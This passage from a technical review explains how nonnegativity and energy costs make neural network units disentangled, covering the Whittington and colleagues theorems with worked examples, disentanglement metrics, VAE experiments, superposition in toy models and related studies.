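Specialised units also have a drawback. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues argued that neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and flexible behaviour, are useful because many of them respond to combinations of variables. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects.

Their argument concerns a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the units' activities. Suppose that two factors, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and the readout should compute their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If every unit depends on only one factor, the weighted sum always has the form f(a) + g(b), however many units there are. Its values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must therefore add up to the same total as its values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). For XOR these totals are 0 and 2, so no choice of weights can produce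 it.

One mixed unit solves the problem. The ReLU unit max(0, a + b − 1) is active only when both factors are 1, and

a + b − 2 max(0, a + b − 1)

gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. The mixing has to be nonlinear, because a unit that carries a + b adds nothing that the readout could not calculate itself. Rigotti and colleagues found that the recorded activity had many dimensions, which lets a linear readout compute many different functions. The number of dimensions fell on trials in which the monkeys made mistakes.

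ReLU networks can learn mixed units when a task needs them. Whittington and Dorrell describe an experiment by Jarvis and colleagues in which a network had to compute the XOR of two inputs, a and b, but received a third input that also separated the two answers. When the third input separated them by a large distance, the network relied on it and represented the four cases with two hidden units. When the distance was small, the network used four hidden units, each responding to one combination of a and b. Whittington and Dorrell show that comparing the energy use of the two solutions predicts the same switch. Nonnegativity and low energy can therefore favour mixed units too, depending on what the network has to compute.

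Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi reported in 2024 that a ReLU can produce a less disentangled representation than tanh. They trained networks with one hidden layer and compared the geometry of the codes, which depends on the distances between activity patterns. Tanh networks tended to learn codes organised by the required outputs, while ReLU networks kept more of the structure of the inputs. They attributed this difference to the asymmetry of the ReLU, which is flat on one side and keeps rising on the other. This asymmetry leads different units to specialise in different regions of the input space. A region usually corresponds to a combination of factors, so a specialised unit can still respond to a mixture of them.

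Their results show that a ReLU doesn't reliably improve every property that researchers call disentanglement. They don't directly contradict the results of Driscoll and colleagues, because rotating a code leaves its geometry unchanged, so a tanh network can have a neatly organised code in which no unit follows a single factor.

The order of training also matters. Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks on seven tasks in sequence, using a method that protects the weights most important for earlier tasks. Most units took part in both of the decision tasks that differ in what to ignore, whereas networks without this protection had clearly separate groups of units for the two tasks. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks also showed broad mixing. Both sets of networks used the same activation function, so nonnegativity cannot explain the difference between them.

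Whittington and colleagues suggest that animals trained for a long time on a few kinds of trial may simply learn to recognise each kind, which would favour mixed units. They expect separate units when the animal must handle new combinations of familiar factors.

Neurons in the brain can form functional groups even if each neuron responds to more than one variable. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes each recorded neuron by 16 numbers, covering four trial types and four periods within each trial. In both the prefrontal and the parietal cortex, these response profiles were distributed less evenly than they would be if neurons mixed variables at random.

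## The proof that nonnegativity and low energy separate independent factors, 2022 to 2023

Experiments with recurrent networks showed that nonnegative units often specialise, but each comparison of activation functions changed something besides whether activity could be negative. In 2022, Whittington and colleagues proved that if a code is a linear function of independent factors, has no negative activities and uses as little energy as possible, each unit depends on at most one factor. Energy here means the average squared activity, summed over the units.

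The proof depends on the bias, the constant part of a unit's activity. Independent factors sometimes reach their extremes at the same time, so the activity of a unit that mixes several factors can drop lower than that of a unit that carries only one. The mixed unit therefore needs a larger bias to stay nonnegative, which raises its average activity.

### What mixing costs

Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, are uniform between −1 and 1, so each has mean 0 and variance 1/3. Two units can carry one factor each:

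z₁ = e₁ + 1

z₂ = e₂ + 1

A bias of 1 is the smallest that keeps these activities nonnegative. The mean squared activity of each unit is its variance plus the square of its mean, or 1/3 + 1 = 4/3.

Now rotate the code by 45 degrees before adding the biases:

z₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 + √2

z₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/√2 + √2

Each unit still has a variance of 1/3. But e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂ can both fall to −2, so each unit now needs a bias of 2/√2 = √2 and has an energy of 1/3 + 2 = 7/3.

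| Code | Total variance | Total squared bias | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per unit | 2/3 | 2 | 8/3 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2/3 | 4 | 14/3 |

When the code is rotated by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, its energy is 8/3 + 2 sin 2θ. The energy rises as soon as the rotation begins and is already 13 per cent higher at 5 degrees.

If activities could be negative, the units would need no bias, and every rotation would have the same energy, 2/3. Without a penalty on energy, the rotated code would be as good as the original, despite its larger biases. When units can have any bias, nonnegativity therefore breaks the rotational symmetry only in combination with the energy penalty, although Whittington and Dorrell describe nonnegativity as the constraint that breaks it.

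### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 extends the example to any number of factors and units. Each factor has mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a, and its distribution can otherwise have any shape. The code is z = Me + b, where the entry Mⱼₖ gives the effect of factor k on unit j. The units' variances must add up to a fixed total C. Without this constraint, the lowest-energy code would set every unit to zero.

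1. The factors have mean 0, so the mean activity of unit j is its bias bⱼ, and its energy is its variance plus bⱼ².
2. Before adding the bias, the lowest value the unit can reach is −a Σₖ|Mⱼₖ|, because independent factors can all take their least favourable values together. The smallest possible bias is therefore a Σₖ|Mⱼₖ|, and any larger bias wastes energy.
3. Squaring this bias gives a² Σₖ Mⱼₖ² plus a term a²|Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ| for every ordered pair of different factors k and l.
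4. The variance of unit j is σ² Σₖ Mⱼₖ², so the squared entries of M add up to C/σ² over all units.

The total energy is then

(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The part that contains C is the same for all codes with total variance C. The remaining sum measures mixing. It is never negative, and it is zero only if no unit depends on more than one factor. In the example, the first part is 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, and the mixing sum is 0 for separate units and 2 for rotated ones.

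In this proof, independence lets the variances add up and guarantees that the factors can reach their extremes at the same time, which dependent factors may not be able to do.

A unit can also encode a factor with its sign reversed. The activity 1 − e₁ has the same energy as 1 + e₁, so a minimum-energy unit may be most active when its factor is lowest.

Theorem 1 does not guarantee that the code represents every factor. A single unit with activity √2e₁ + √2 has a variance of 2/3 and an energy of 8/3, the same as the pair of separate units, but contains no information about e₂. To keep every factor, the code needs a task that depends on all of them.

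### Theorem 2 and the cost of weights

In Theorem 2, the network receives data x = De, in which a matrix D has mixed the factors, and it must reconstruct the data from its code as x = Wz + bₓ. W contains the readout weights, which turn the code into the output. The corrected theorem makes four assumptions:

- The code is a linear function of the factors and has no negative activities.
- The reconstruction is exact.
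- The columns of D are at right angles and have equal lengths, so each factor moves the data in its own direction and all factors move it equally strongly.
- The squared readout weights add up to a fixed number K.

Under these assumptions, every minimum-energy code is disentangled, and every factor has at least one unit. The published version did not assume linearity. Whittington and colleagues added the assumption after a counterexample showed that the theorem was false without it.

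The last assumption prevents the network from avoiding the energy cost by rescaling. Halving every activity and doubling every readout weight leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the energy to a quarter. Repeating this brings the energy arbitrarily close to zero. The published theorem required only that the weights be finite, which allows the rescaling to continue indefinitely, so no code had the minimum energy. With K fixed, shrinking the activities would eventually require larger weights than K allows.

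Fixing K also makes the network represent every factor strongly enough. If a code carries some factor only faintly, the readout must amplify it with large weights. The amount of variance this requires can be worked out as follows:

1. A code for k factors has k perpendicular directions, with strengths λ₁ to λₖ. Its total variance is σ² Σλᵢ².
2. If s is the length of D's columns, the cheapest exact readout has squared weights adding up to s² Σ1/λᵢ², which cannot exceed K.
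3. The product of Σλᵢ² and Σ1/λᵢ² is at least k², with equality only when all the strengths are the same.
4. The total variance is therefore at least k²σ²s²/K.

Putting this bound into the energy formula from Theorem 1 shows that the energy is at least (σ² + a²)k²s²/K plus the mixing sum. A code reaches the bound if it represents all factors equally strongly and gives each factor its own units.

The weight cost also rules out mixtures that are not rotations, such as adding half of one activity to another. Suppose the data are the two uniform factors themselves, K is 2, and one unit carries e₁ + ½e₂ while the other carries e₂. Both activities are scaled up by about 6 per cent to keep the readout weights within K. Their energy is then 4.5, compared with 2.67 when each unit carries one factor.

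The condition on D is strict, but large random matrices nearly satisfy it. If D has 50 rows, six columns and independent random entries with mean 0, the angle between two columns typically differs from 90 degrees by about 8 degrees, and this difference shrinks as the number of rows grows.

For other matrices, Whittington and colleagues expect the factors to separate when the penalty on weights is small, but they have not proved it. Their argument is informal. If two factors move the data in similar directions, the data change a lot with the sum of the factors and little with their difference. A code with one unit for the sum and another for the difference can adjust the strength of each separately, which may reduce the penalty on weights. The mixing sum still favours one factor per unit, so the result depends on which of the two terms has more influence.

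### Separate units for categories

A network may also have to represent categories, only one of which applies at a time. Categories cannot reach their extremes together, so the bias argument does not cover this case. Whittington and colleagues proved a separate theorem for equally likely categories, again with fixed readout weights and an equal-strength condition on the data. Here the units need no bias, and the minimum-energy code gives each category its own units.

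Here the separation comes from the angles between activity patterns. Suppose two categories have patterns of length 1, and the readout must turn each pattern into a separate output of 1. If the patterns are at right angles, the squared readout weights add up to 2. If they are 60 degrees apart, the squared weights add up to 2.67, because the readout has to magnify a smaller difference. The sum is therefore smallest when the patterns are at right angles, and two nonnegative patterns at right angles cannot share an active unit.

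### Two scores for disentanglement

Whittington and colleagues measured separation with two scores based on mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Their own score, the mutual information ratio (MIR), starts from the units. For each active unit, they divide its largest mutual information with any factor by the total of its mutual information with all the factors. If r is the average of these ratios and there are F factors, then

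MIR = (r − 1/F) / (1 − 1/F)

MIR is 1 if every unit is informative about only one factor, and 0 if every unit is equally informative about all of them. Even a little information about other factors lowers it noticeably. A unit with 1.5 bits about one factor and 0.1 bits about each of five others scores only 0.70.

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). The gap for each factor is the difference between the two highest values of mutual information that any units have with it, divided by the factor's entropy, which is its total uncertainty. MIG is the average over the factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) estimates it from 10,000 data points after sorting each unit's values into 20 bins.

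The two scores can give opposite results. If two units carry identical copies of one factor, the gap for that factor is zero, although neither unit is mixed. If instead e₁ and e₂ are independent random digits from 0 to 9, and the only active unit has the activity e₁ + 10e₂, that unit determines both digits, so MIG is 1 when measured exactly. But the unit is equally informative about both digits, so MIR is 0.

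Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* that MIG measures only compactness (whether each factor is confined to few units), while MIR measures only modularity (whether each unit follows few factors). MIR is the more relevant score here because the theorems are about modularity.

### Removing one constraint at a time

The simplest experiment used six independent factors, uniform between 0 and 1. The inputs were a random rotation of the factors, and the targets were six random linear combinations of them. Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with a single hidden layer of 188 units on 200,000 examples. The loss contained the squared prediction error and three further terms:

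- a penalty on squared activities, with a strength of 0.001;
- a penalty on squared weights, with a strength of 0.0001;
- a penalty on negative activities, 2 × max(−a, 0) for each activity a.

With all three penalties, the hidden layer split into a separate group of units for each factor. Without any of them, the units were mixed. Removing any single penalty also led to mixed units, in averages over five random starts. The theory predicts this because each penalty rules out a different alternative. Without the penalty on negative activities, every rotation has the same total penalty. Without the activity penalty, a mixed unit can have a large bias without increasing the total. Without the weight penalty, the network can shrink its activities until the activity penalty is negligible.

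The random targets do not meet the condition that factors move the output in perpendicular directions with equal strength, because six random columns with six entries each are usually far from perpendicular. The factors therefore also separate in some cases that Theorem 2 does not cover.

The penalty on negative activities is soft, but at this strength it works almost like a hard limit. Lowering a unit's bias reduces energy at a rate of 0.002 times the unit's mean activity, and increases the penalty at a rate of 2 times the proportion of inputs for which the unit is negative. If the mean activity is 1, the two rates are equal when the unit is negative for one input in a thousand.

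The penalty leaves the network linear, so these networks test the theory directly. But a ReLU allows a unit to be a nonlinear function of the factors, and Whittington and colleagues have only experimental evidence for that case.

### Deep networks and autoencoders

Whittington and colleagues next trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 180 to 188 units on the same task, applying the penalties to every layer. All five layers learned disentangled codes. When they cubed each input but kept the targets the same, the early layers mixed the factors and only the later layers separated them.

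Each input is now the cube of a mixture, so the network has to undo the cube before it can undo the mixing and recover the factors. This would explain why units in the early layers depend on several factors. Whittington and colleagues conjecture that nonnegativity and low energy make every layer as disentangled, and as close to a linear function of the factors, as its computation allows.

The targets in these tasks gave the network information about the factors, but autoencoders have to find the factors from the data alone. Whittington and colleagues mixed six uniform factors into 50 measurements with random weights and trained a linear encoder and decoder with ten units between them. The units separated the factors only when all the constraints were present. The four extra units didn't prevent this, since several units can encode the same factor without mixing it with another.

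The result was the same for nonlinear data. A random ReLU network with 28 hidden units turned the six factors into 50 measurements, and the encoder and decoder had three hidden layers each. No theorem guarantees success here, and in general many different sets of independent variables can explain a nonlinear mixture equally well. The network that generated the data had a single layer of ReLUs, a fairly simple nonlinearity, so the result may not carry over to more complicated mixtures.

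### Variational autoencoders

Whittington and colleagues then turned to images, using variational autoencoders (VAEs). For each image, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance v for every unit. The network draws a random value from the corresponding Gaussian distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the image from these values. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for each unit, known as the KL divergence:

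½(μ² + v − 1 − ln v)

This penalty is lowest for a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, which is called the prior. Whittington and colleagues used the β-VAE as the standard method for comparison. It multiplies the penalty by a number β to encourage disentanglement.

The μ² term already acts as an energy cost, so Whittington and colleagues did not add another. They made the means nonnegative and penalised the squared weights in the decoder's fully connected layers. Their main text describes a ReLU on the means, while the appendix lists a penalty of strength 100 on negative values. They acknowledge that nonnegative means are an odd match for a prior centred on zero, and chose the combination to make comparison easier.

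The main test used Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated images of an object in a room, with six factors such as the object's shape and the colour of the floor. The networks had ten units. The constrained networks' MIG score rose as the weight penalty increased from 0.01 to 1, and was generally higher than that of any β-VAE trained for comparison. The constrained networks also reconstructed the images well. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes with five factors, they again generally scored higher. The β-VAEs with high scores on dSprites reconstructed the images badly because they had stopped using some of their units.

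Adding a ReLU to an ordinary β-VAE also raised its MIG score on Shapes3D. This is the best evidence from images that nonnegativity itself helps, because the other comparison also changes the weight penalty. But MIG measures how well each factor is confined to one unit, and it can be high even if that unit encodes other factors too, so these scores do not directly confirm that each unit followed only one factor.

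### Later tests on images

Hsu and colleagues, including Whittington and Dorrell, later tested BioAE, an autoencoder with these constraints, on four image datasets. They gave it twice as many units as factors and measured modularity with InfoM, a version of MIR that first divides each mutual information value by the factor's entropy. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal repeated the comparison on three of the datasets with a different network architecture in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024).

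| InfoM score | Plain autoencoder (Hsu and colleagues) | BioAE (Hsu and colleagues) | Plain autoencoder (Baykal and colleagues) | BioAE (Baykal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| MPI3D | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Isaac3D | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Falcor3D | 0.39 | 0.54 | – | – |

The constraints improved modularity on every collection in Hsu and colleagues' test, but made almost no difference in the test by Baykal and colleagues. For a second modularity score, both teams trained a predictor for each factor and measured how far each unit was important to only one predictor. With the constraints, this score rose on all four collections for Hsu and colleagues. For Baykal and colleagues, it rose on MPI3D and Isaac3D but fell from 0.52 to 0.41 on Shapes3D.

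Differences in architecture and tuning may explain the disagreement. Even the plain autoencoder scored 0.41 in one study and 0.55 in the other on the same images. Neither study tested nonnegativity separately from the penalties on activity and weights, so the scores reflect their combined effect.

In Hsu and colleagues' test, BioAE averaged 0.54 over the four collections, and β-VAE averaged 0.59. Their own method, which restricts each unit to ten learned values and strongly penalises large weights, averaged 0.76. On realistic images, nonnegativity and low energy therefore seem to help modestly at best, and they do not separate factors as cleanly as they did with six artificial ones.

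### A ReLU without an energy cost

The KL penalty can serve as an energy cost only if it depends on how large the activities are. Vafaii and Yates (2026), in *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, studied a case where it does not. They compared a VAE whose units produce random whole-number spike counts with a Gaussian VAE whose sampled activities pass through a ReLU. Both had linear encoders and reconstructed small patches of natural scenes.

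In the spiking model, the KL penalty is proportional to each unit's baseline firing rate. Raising the penalty's weight β from 0.01 to 8 reduced average activity nearly 100-fold. In the rectified Gaussian model, average activity stayed flat and reconstruction got worse. The proportion of zeros levelled off at about 50 per cent, which is what a ReLU produces from a Gaussian centred on zero.

Vafaii and Yates attribute this to the form of the Gaussian penalty, which depends on the distance between a unit's mean and the prior's mean. A mean of 1,000 therefore adds no penalty if the prior has the same mean. Whittington and colleagues kept the prior's mean at zero and made the encoder's means nonnegative, so in their networks a larger mean did increase the penalty.

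Vafaii and Yates measured activity and sparsity but not disentanglement, so their results do not contradict the VAE experiments on Shapes3D. But they show that adding a ReLU to a VAE does not necessarily impose the energy penalty that the theorems require.

### Sparsity depends on the distribution

Whittington and colleagues conclude that sparsity does not explain the effect of a ReLU, because the absolute-value penalty failed to separate their six uniform factors. Penalising the absolute size of the weights failed too.

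Their explanation is geometric. With two units, all codes with the same total absolute activity lie on a diamond whose corners are on the axes. Two uniform factors fill a square, which fits the diamond best when rotated by 45 degrees, so each unit mixes both factors equally.

Factors with other distributions do not fill a square. The table below gives the average absolute activity, summed over two units, for three distributions. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides, so most values are small and a few are large.

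| Distribution of each factor | One factor per unit | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian with variance 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Laplace with scale 1 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

For the Laplace factors, separate units have a lower penalty than mixed ones, so the same penalty favours disentanglement. For Gaussian factors, the penalty is the same for separate and mixed units, just as ICA cannot find a rotation for Gaussian data. The claim that sparsity does not disentangle is therefore correct for the uniform factors that Whittington and colleagues tested, but not for factors in general. Their own experiment with categories is another exception, because an absolute-value penalty did separate the units.

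Even for uniform factors, the absolute-value penalty fails only because activities can be negative. When activities must be nonnegative, a unit's average absolute activity is its mean, which equals its bias. The total is then 2 for separate units and 2.83 for units rotated by 45 degrees, so the penalty is now lower for separate units instead of rotated ones. This supports Whittington and colleagues' view that nonnegativity is responsible for the separation in their experiments.

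The bias argument requires each factor to have a lowest value. A factor with a Laplace distribution can be arbitrarily far below zero, so a linear unit that encodes it can go negative whatever finite bias is added, and neither theorem applies.

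## ReLU networks with more features than units, 2022 to 2026

The theorems of Whittington and colleagues apply to networks with at least one unit per factor, but large networks may have fewer. A language model can hold information about people whose names make up less than one in a million of the words it is trained on. Researchers who study such networks usually call the factors features, which can be anything a network represents about its input, such as a curve at one place in an image or a mention of a particular person. Most features are absent from most inputs.

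In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions, which they call superposition. In their experiments, nonnegativity in the hidden layer helps features line up with units, but nonnegativity at the output lets features share units with little error.

### Privileged axes

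Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes its axes special. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model, have no privileged basis because any invertible matrix Q can mix their coordinates, just as in a linear autoencoder. A ReLU layer has one because its only symmetries are reordering its units and rescaling them by positive factors. It makes sense to ask what a single unit represents only in a layer with a privileged basis.

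However, a ReLU does not guarantee one feature per unit. Suppose two features, a and b, lie between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units have activities a + b and a − b + 1. Neither activity is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the next layer can recover both features exactly. As in the bias argument, this code is worse than separate units only if larger activities are penalised.

Both units in this example are mixed, but there is no superposition because the two units represent two features in perpendicular directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each one. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* likewise treats superposition as only one possible explanation for mixed units.

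### Why a ReLU at the output makes sharing cheap

Elhage and colleagues began with a network that compresses n features into m units and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Column Wᵢ is the direction in which feature i moves the hidden activities. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. The hidden activities can be negative, and only the output must be nonnegative.

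Without the ReLU, the best network gives the m most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest, much as PCA would. If two directions overlapped, the presence of one feature would change the output for the other. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. When only feature i is present, with a value of 1, it adds an error for feature j of

- (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² in the linear network;
- ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)² in the network with a ReLU.

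If the directions are more than 90 degrees apart, Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative. With no bias, the ReLU then sets the interference to zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature.

Two features can therefore share a single unit if one has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1:

| Features | Hidden activity | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
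| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

This is the reverse of an ON-OFF pair, since one signed unit carries two nonnegative features. Reconstruction fails only when both features are present. If each is present with probability p and they are equally important, the expected error is p²/3. Giving the unit to one feature and always guessing the average of the other has an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the unit gives a lower error when p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 the error is about a ninth as large. Shi and colleagues note that a linear decoder cannot benefit in this way, because it leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are.

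How a network with two units arranges five features depends on how often the features are absent. When all five are always present, the network represents the two most important in perpendicular directions and drops the others. When each is absent 80 per cent of the time, it represents four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, all five form a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so some interference is positive. A negative bias can remove this interference, but it also reduces the output for features that are present.

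Sparsity matters partly because it affects the shape of a feature's distribution. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis and colleagues analysed a related model with a quadratic activation function. As Shi and colleagues explain, whether features share dimensions in this model depends on their kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred feature divided by the square of its variance. Features of intermediate importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. Uniform factors like those in Whittington and colleagues' experiments have a kurtosis of 1.8, so they would not share dimensions in this model.

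The number of units a layer needs also depends on how the next stage decodes its output. Shi and colleagues compare results for d features, of which at most k are present at once. For a single linear map to recover every such combination approximately, the number of units must grow nearly as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can do this with a number of units proportional to k log(d/k). In both cases, the required number of units grows only logarithmically with d, so a layer can hold far more features than it has units if few occur together.

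### A ReLU in the hidden layer

In the first model, one can rotate all the hidden activities without changing the output, so individual units have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues next applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well. With ten features and five units, the features lined up with the units. Every unit represented one feature when each feature was present at least half the time, but each feature used a pair of units when each was present 4 per cent of the time or less. Five units form ten pairs, which matches the number of features. They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, so the solutions shown are close to the best available, though they report that typical solutions were often similar.

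This task does not actually need the hidden ReLU. If the hidden units have biases, the network makes all of them positive and keeps the activities in the range where the ReLU does nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore switched to a task that does need it, computing the absolute value of each feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A network that computes each feature separately needs an ON-OFF pair of units for each one, and a network with three features and six units learned this arrangement. The main experiment had 100 features but only 40 units, enough for 20 pairs. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, and its nonzero values were uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

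| Chance that a feature is present | Average number present | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | all follow one feature |
| 0.3 | 30 | all follow one feature |
| 0.1 | 10 | a few slightly mixed |
| 0.03 | 3 | a few highly mixed, for unimportant features |
| 0.01 | 1 | more mixed units |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | all highly mixed |

As the features become rarer, the units go from single-feature to mixed, although the activation function and the number of units stay the same. When many features are present together, a shared unit responds to several at once and the errors add up, but this seldom happens when features are rare. Importance also falls so steeply that the first 20 features carry almost 99 per cent of the total, so a network can easily do without sharing units.

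Elhage and colleagues traced how some of the shared units work. One type has input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1, the unit's activity is 2, which contributes the correct 1 to the first output but an unwanted 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activity is ½, which contributes the correct 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. Another unit strongly inhibits the second output whenever the first feature is positive. This makes the unwanted contribution negative, so the output ReLU sets it to zero.

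Many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest responses come from its main feature, while its weaker responses come from a mixture of features. A researcher who looks only at the inputs that activate the unit most could therefore conclude that it responds to only one feature.

These networks had no energy penalty. Elhage and colleagues report that adding a penalty on the absolute values of the hidden activities removes superposition from their toy models but increases the loss, because the network stops representing features below a certain importance. A network with too few units can therefore avoid mixing features by representing fewer of them.

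### Mixed units that arise by accident

Units can also become mixed when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), using a network like Elhage and colleagues' first model but with at least as many units as features, no biases, and a penalty λ on the absolute size of the hidden activities. Each training input contained exactly one feature, with a value of 1.

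At the start, random weights connect every feature to every unit. Leaving interference aside, and up to a constant, training changes a weight w of feature i at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ sign(w)

The first term makes weights grow in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Only weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow. This threshold rises as the length of the feature's weight vector, ‖Wᵢ‖, approaches 1, until only one weight remains. The feature usually ends up on the unit it happened to be most strongly connected to at the start.

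Two features can both connect most strongly to the same unit. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one soon loses its connection to that unit. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, and both features stay connected. With n features and m units, any pair has a 1/m chance of sharing the same unit and, if it does, a 1/2 chance of having opposite signs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of mixed units is about n²/(4m).

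Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units, and the number of mixed units followed this formula fairly closely. The formula gives 64 mixed units when there are as many units as features, and 4 when there are 16 times as many. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,000 units, so widening a network is an inefficient way to remove this kind of mixing.

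The result probably depends on the features never occurring together. If they did, their opposite contributions would cancel at the shared unit, and training would have a reason to separate them. In the discussion below the report, Lecomte and colleagues defend the assumption as fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together. The sharing also requires hidden units that can take both positive and negative values. With a ReLU on the hidden layer, the feature with the negative weight would not activate the unit, so nonnegativity would prevent this kind of sharing. A later paper on the same effect, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, adds that noise in the units can have a similar effect to the penalty.

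Changing a network's initial biases can produce more single-feature units when widening the network does not. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that networks whose biases were initially negative on average learned about as many single-feature units as the best networks trained with an absolute-value penalty, and reached a lower loss. The training objective had not changed, so the difference came from the path that training took.

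### One factor per unit at exact capacity

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved results about classification for networks with enough units and for networks with too few. In their setup, an unknown invertible function maps the factors z to the data, and an encoder maps the data to activities h. The true class probabilities are a softmax of a linear function of z, and the network predicts them with a softmax of a linear readout of h.

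The network needs as many units as there are independent directions in which the factors affect the class probabilities. If it has at least that many, an optimal encoder is a linear function of the factors, apart from any part of the code that the readout ignores. In the true model, the log ratio of two class probabilities is linear in the factors, and in the network it is linear in the activities. An optimal network matches the true probabilities, so the two expressions must be equal. Whittington and colleagues had to assume a linear code, but here linearity follows from the task.

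A linear code can still mix factors. Zhou and Klindt's theorem on single-factor units needs further assumptions:

- The factors are nonnegative. Within each class, they are independent and have exponential distributions, whose rates differ between classes.
- The product of the rates is the same for every class, and all classes are equally likely.
- The class probabilities depend on all the factors, and there are exactly as many units as factors.
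- The activities are nonnegative, and their total variance within classes is fixed.
- Among the networks with the best possible predictions, training selects one with the lowest energy.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. With no spare units, the code is h = Az for an invertible matrix A.
2. If only factor i is present, the activities are a positive multiple of column i of A. They cannot be negative, so neither can any entry of A.
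3. The variance of an exponential variable is the square of its mean. If C is the fixed variance and rᵢ is the mean of factor i within a class, the energy is 2C + 2 Σⱼ Σᵢ﹤ₖ AⱼᵢAⱼₖ E[rᵢrₖ].
4. No term in the sum is negative, and the sum is zero only if every unit depends on a single factor. Since A is invertible, each factor then has its own unit.

Suppose two factors both have a mean of 1, ignoring differences between classes. If two units each carry one factor, their total variance is 2 and their total energy is 4. If the first unit instead carries (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and the second is unchanged, the total variance is still 2 but the total energy rises to 5.

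The sum in step 3 plays the same role as the mixing sum in Whittington and colleagues' proof, but this theorem covers exponential factors instead. Their lower limit is zero, so the units need no bias. A unit cannot encode such a factor with its sign reversed, because the factor has no upper limit and no finite bias would keep the unit's activity nonnegative. As in Theorem 1, fixing the variance stops the network from shrinking its activities.

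### Linear and ReLU outputs over ten seeds

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem with five factors and 100 classes. They compared encoders with linear and ReLU outputs, training each from ten random seeds. They first measured how well a linear function of all the activities recovered the factors, and all the networks scored almost perfectly. They also computed the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each factor with one unit and averages the correlations. Without weight decay, only the networks with a ReLU output and exponentially distributed factors moved towards one factor per unit. In networks with a linear output or with factors on the surface of a sphere, the units still mixed factors.

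Training did not reliably reach the predicted solution. Within a million updates, only three of the ten ReLU networks reached an MCC of 0.90, and the median was 0.88. With weight decay set to 0.03, all ten reached 0.90, and the median was 0.99. Weight decay is a practical substitute for the energy cost here, although it acts on the weights instead of the activities.

Zhou and Klindt then kept this weight decay and changed one condition at a time:

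| Condition | Mean MCC |
|---|---|
| ReLU output, all assumptions on the factors met | 0.994 |
| Leaky ReLU output | 0.987 |
| Linear output | 0.968 |
| Factors correlated at 0.5 within classes | 0.968 |
| Log-normal instead of exponential factors | 0.668 |
| Signs of 10 per cent of factor values flipped | 0.770 |
| Signs of 50 per cent of factor values flipped | 0.049 |

The linear-output result weakens the case that nonnegative activities cause the separation. With weight decay, the units separated almost as well when their activities could be negative. This is surprising, because a penalty on squared weights does not favour any rotation of a linear code. The optimiser may select the axes, since Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Separation did require nonnegative factors, however, and flipping their signs harmed it far more than removing the ReLU did.

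### When there are too few units

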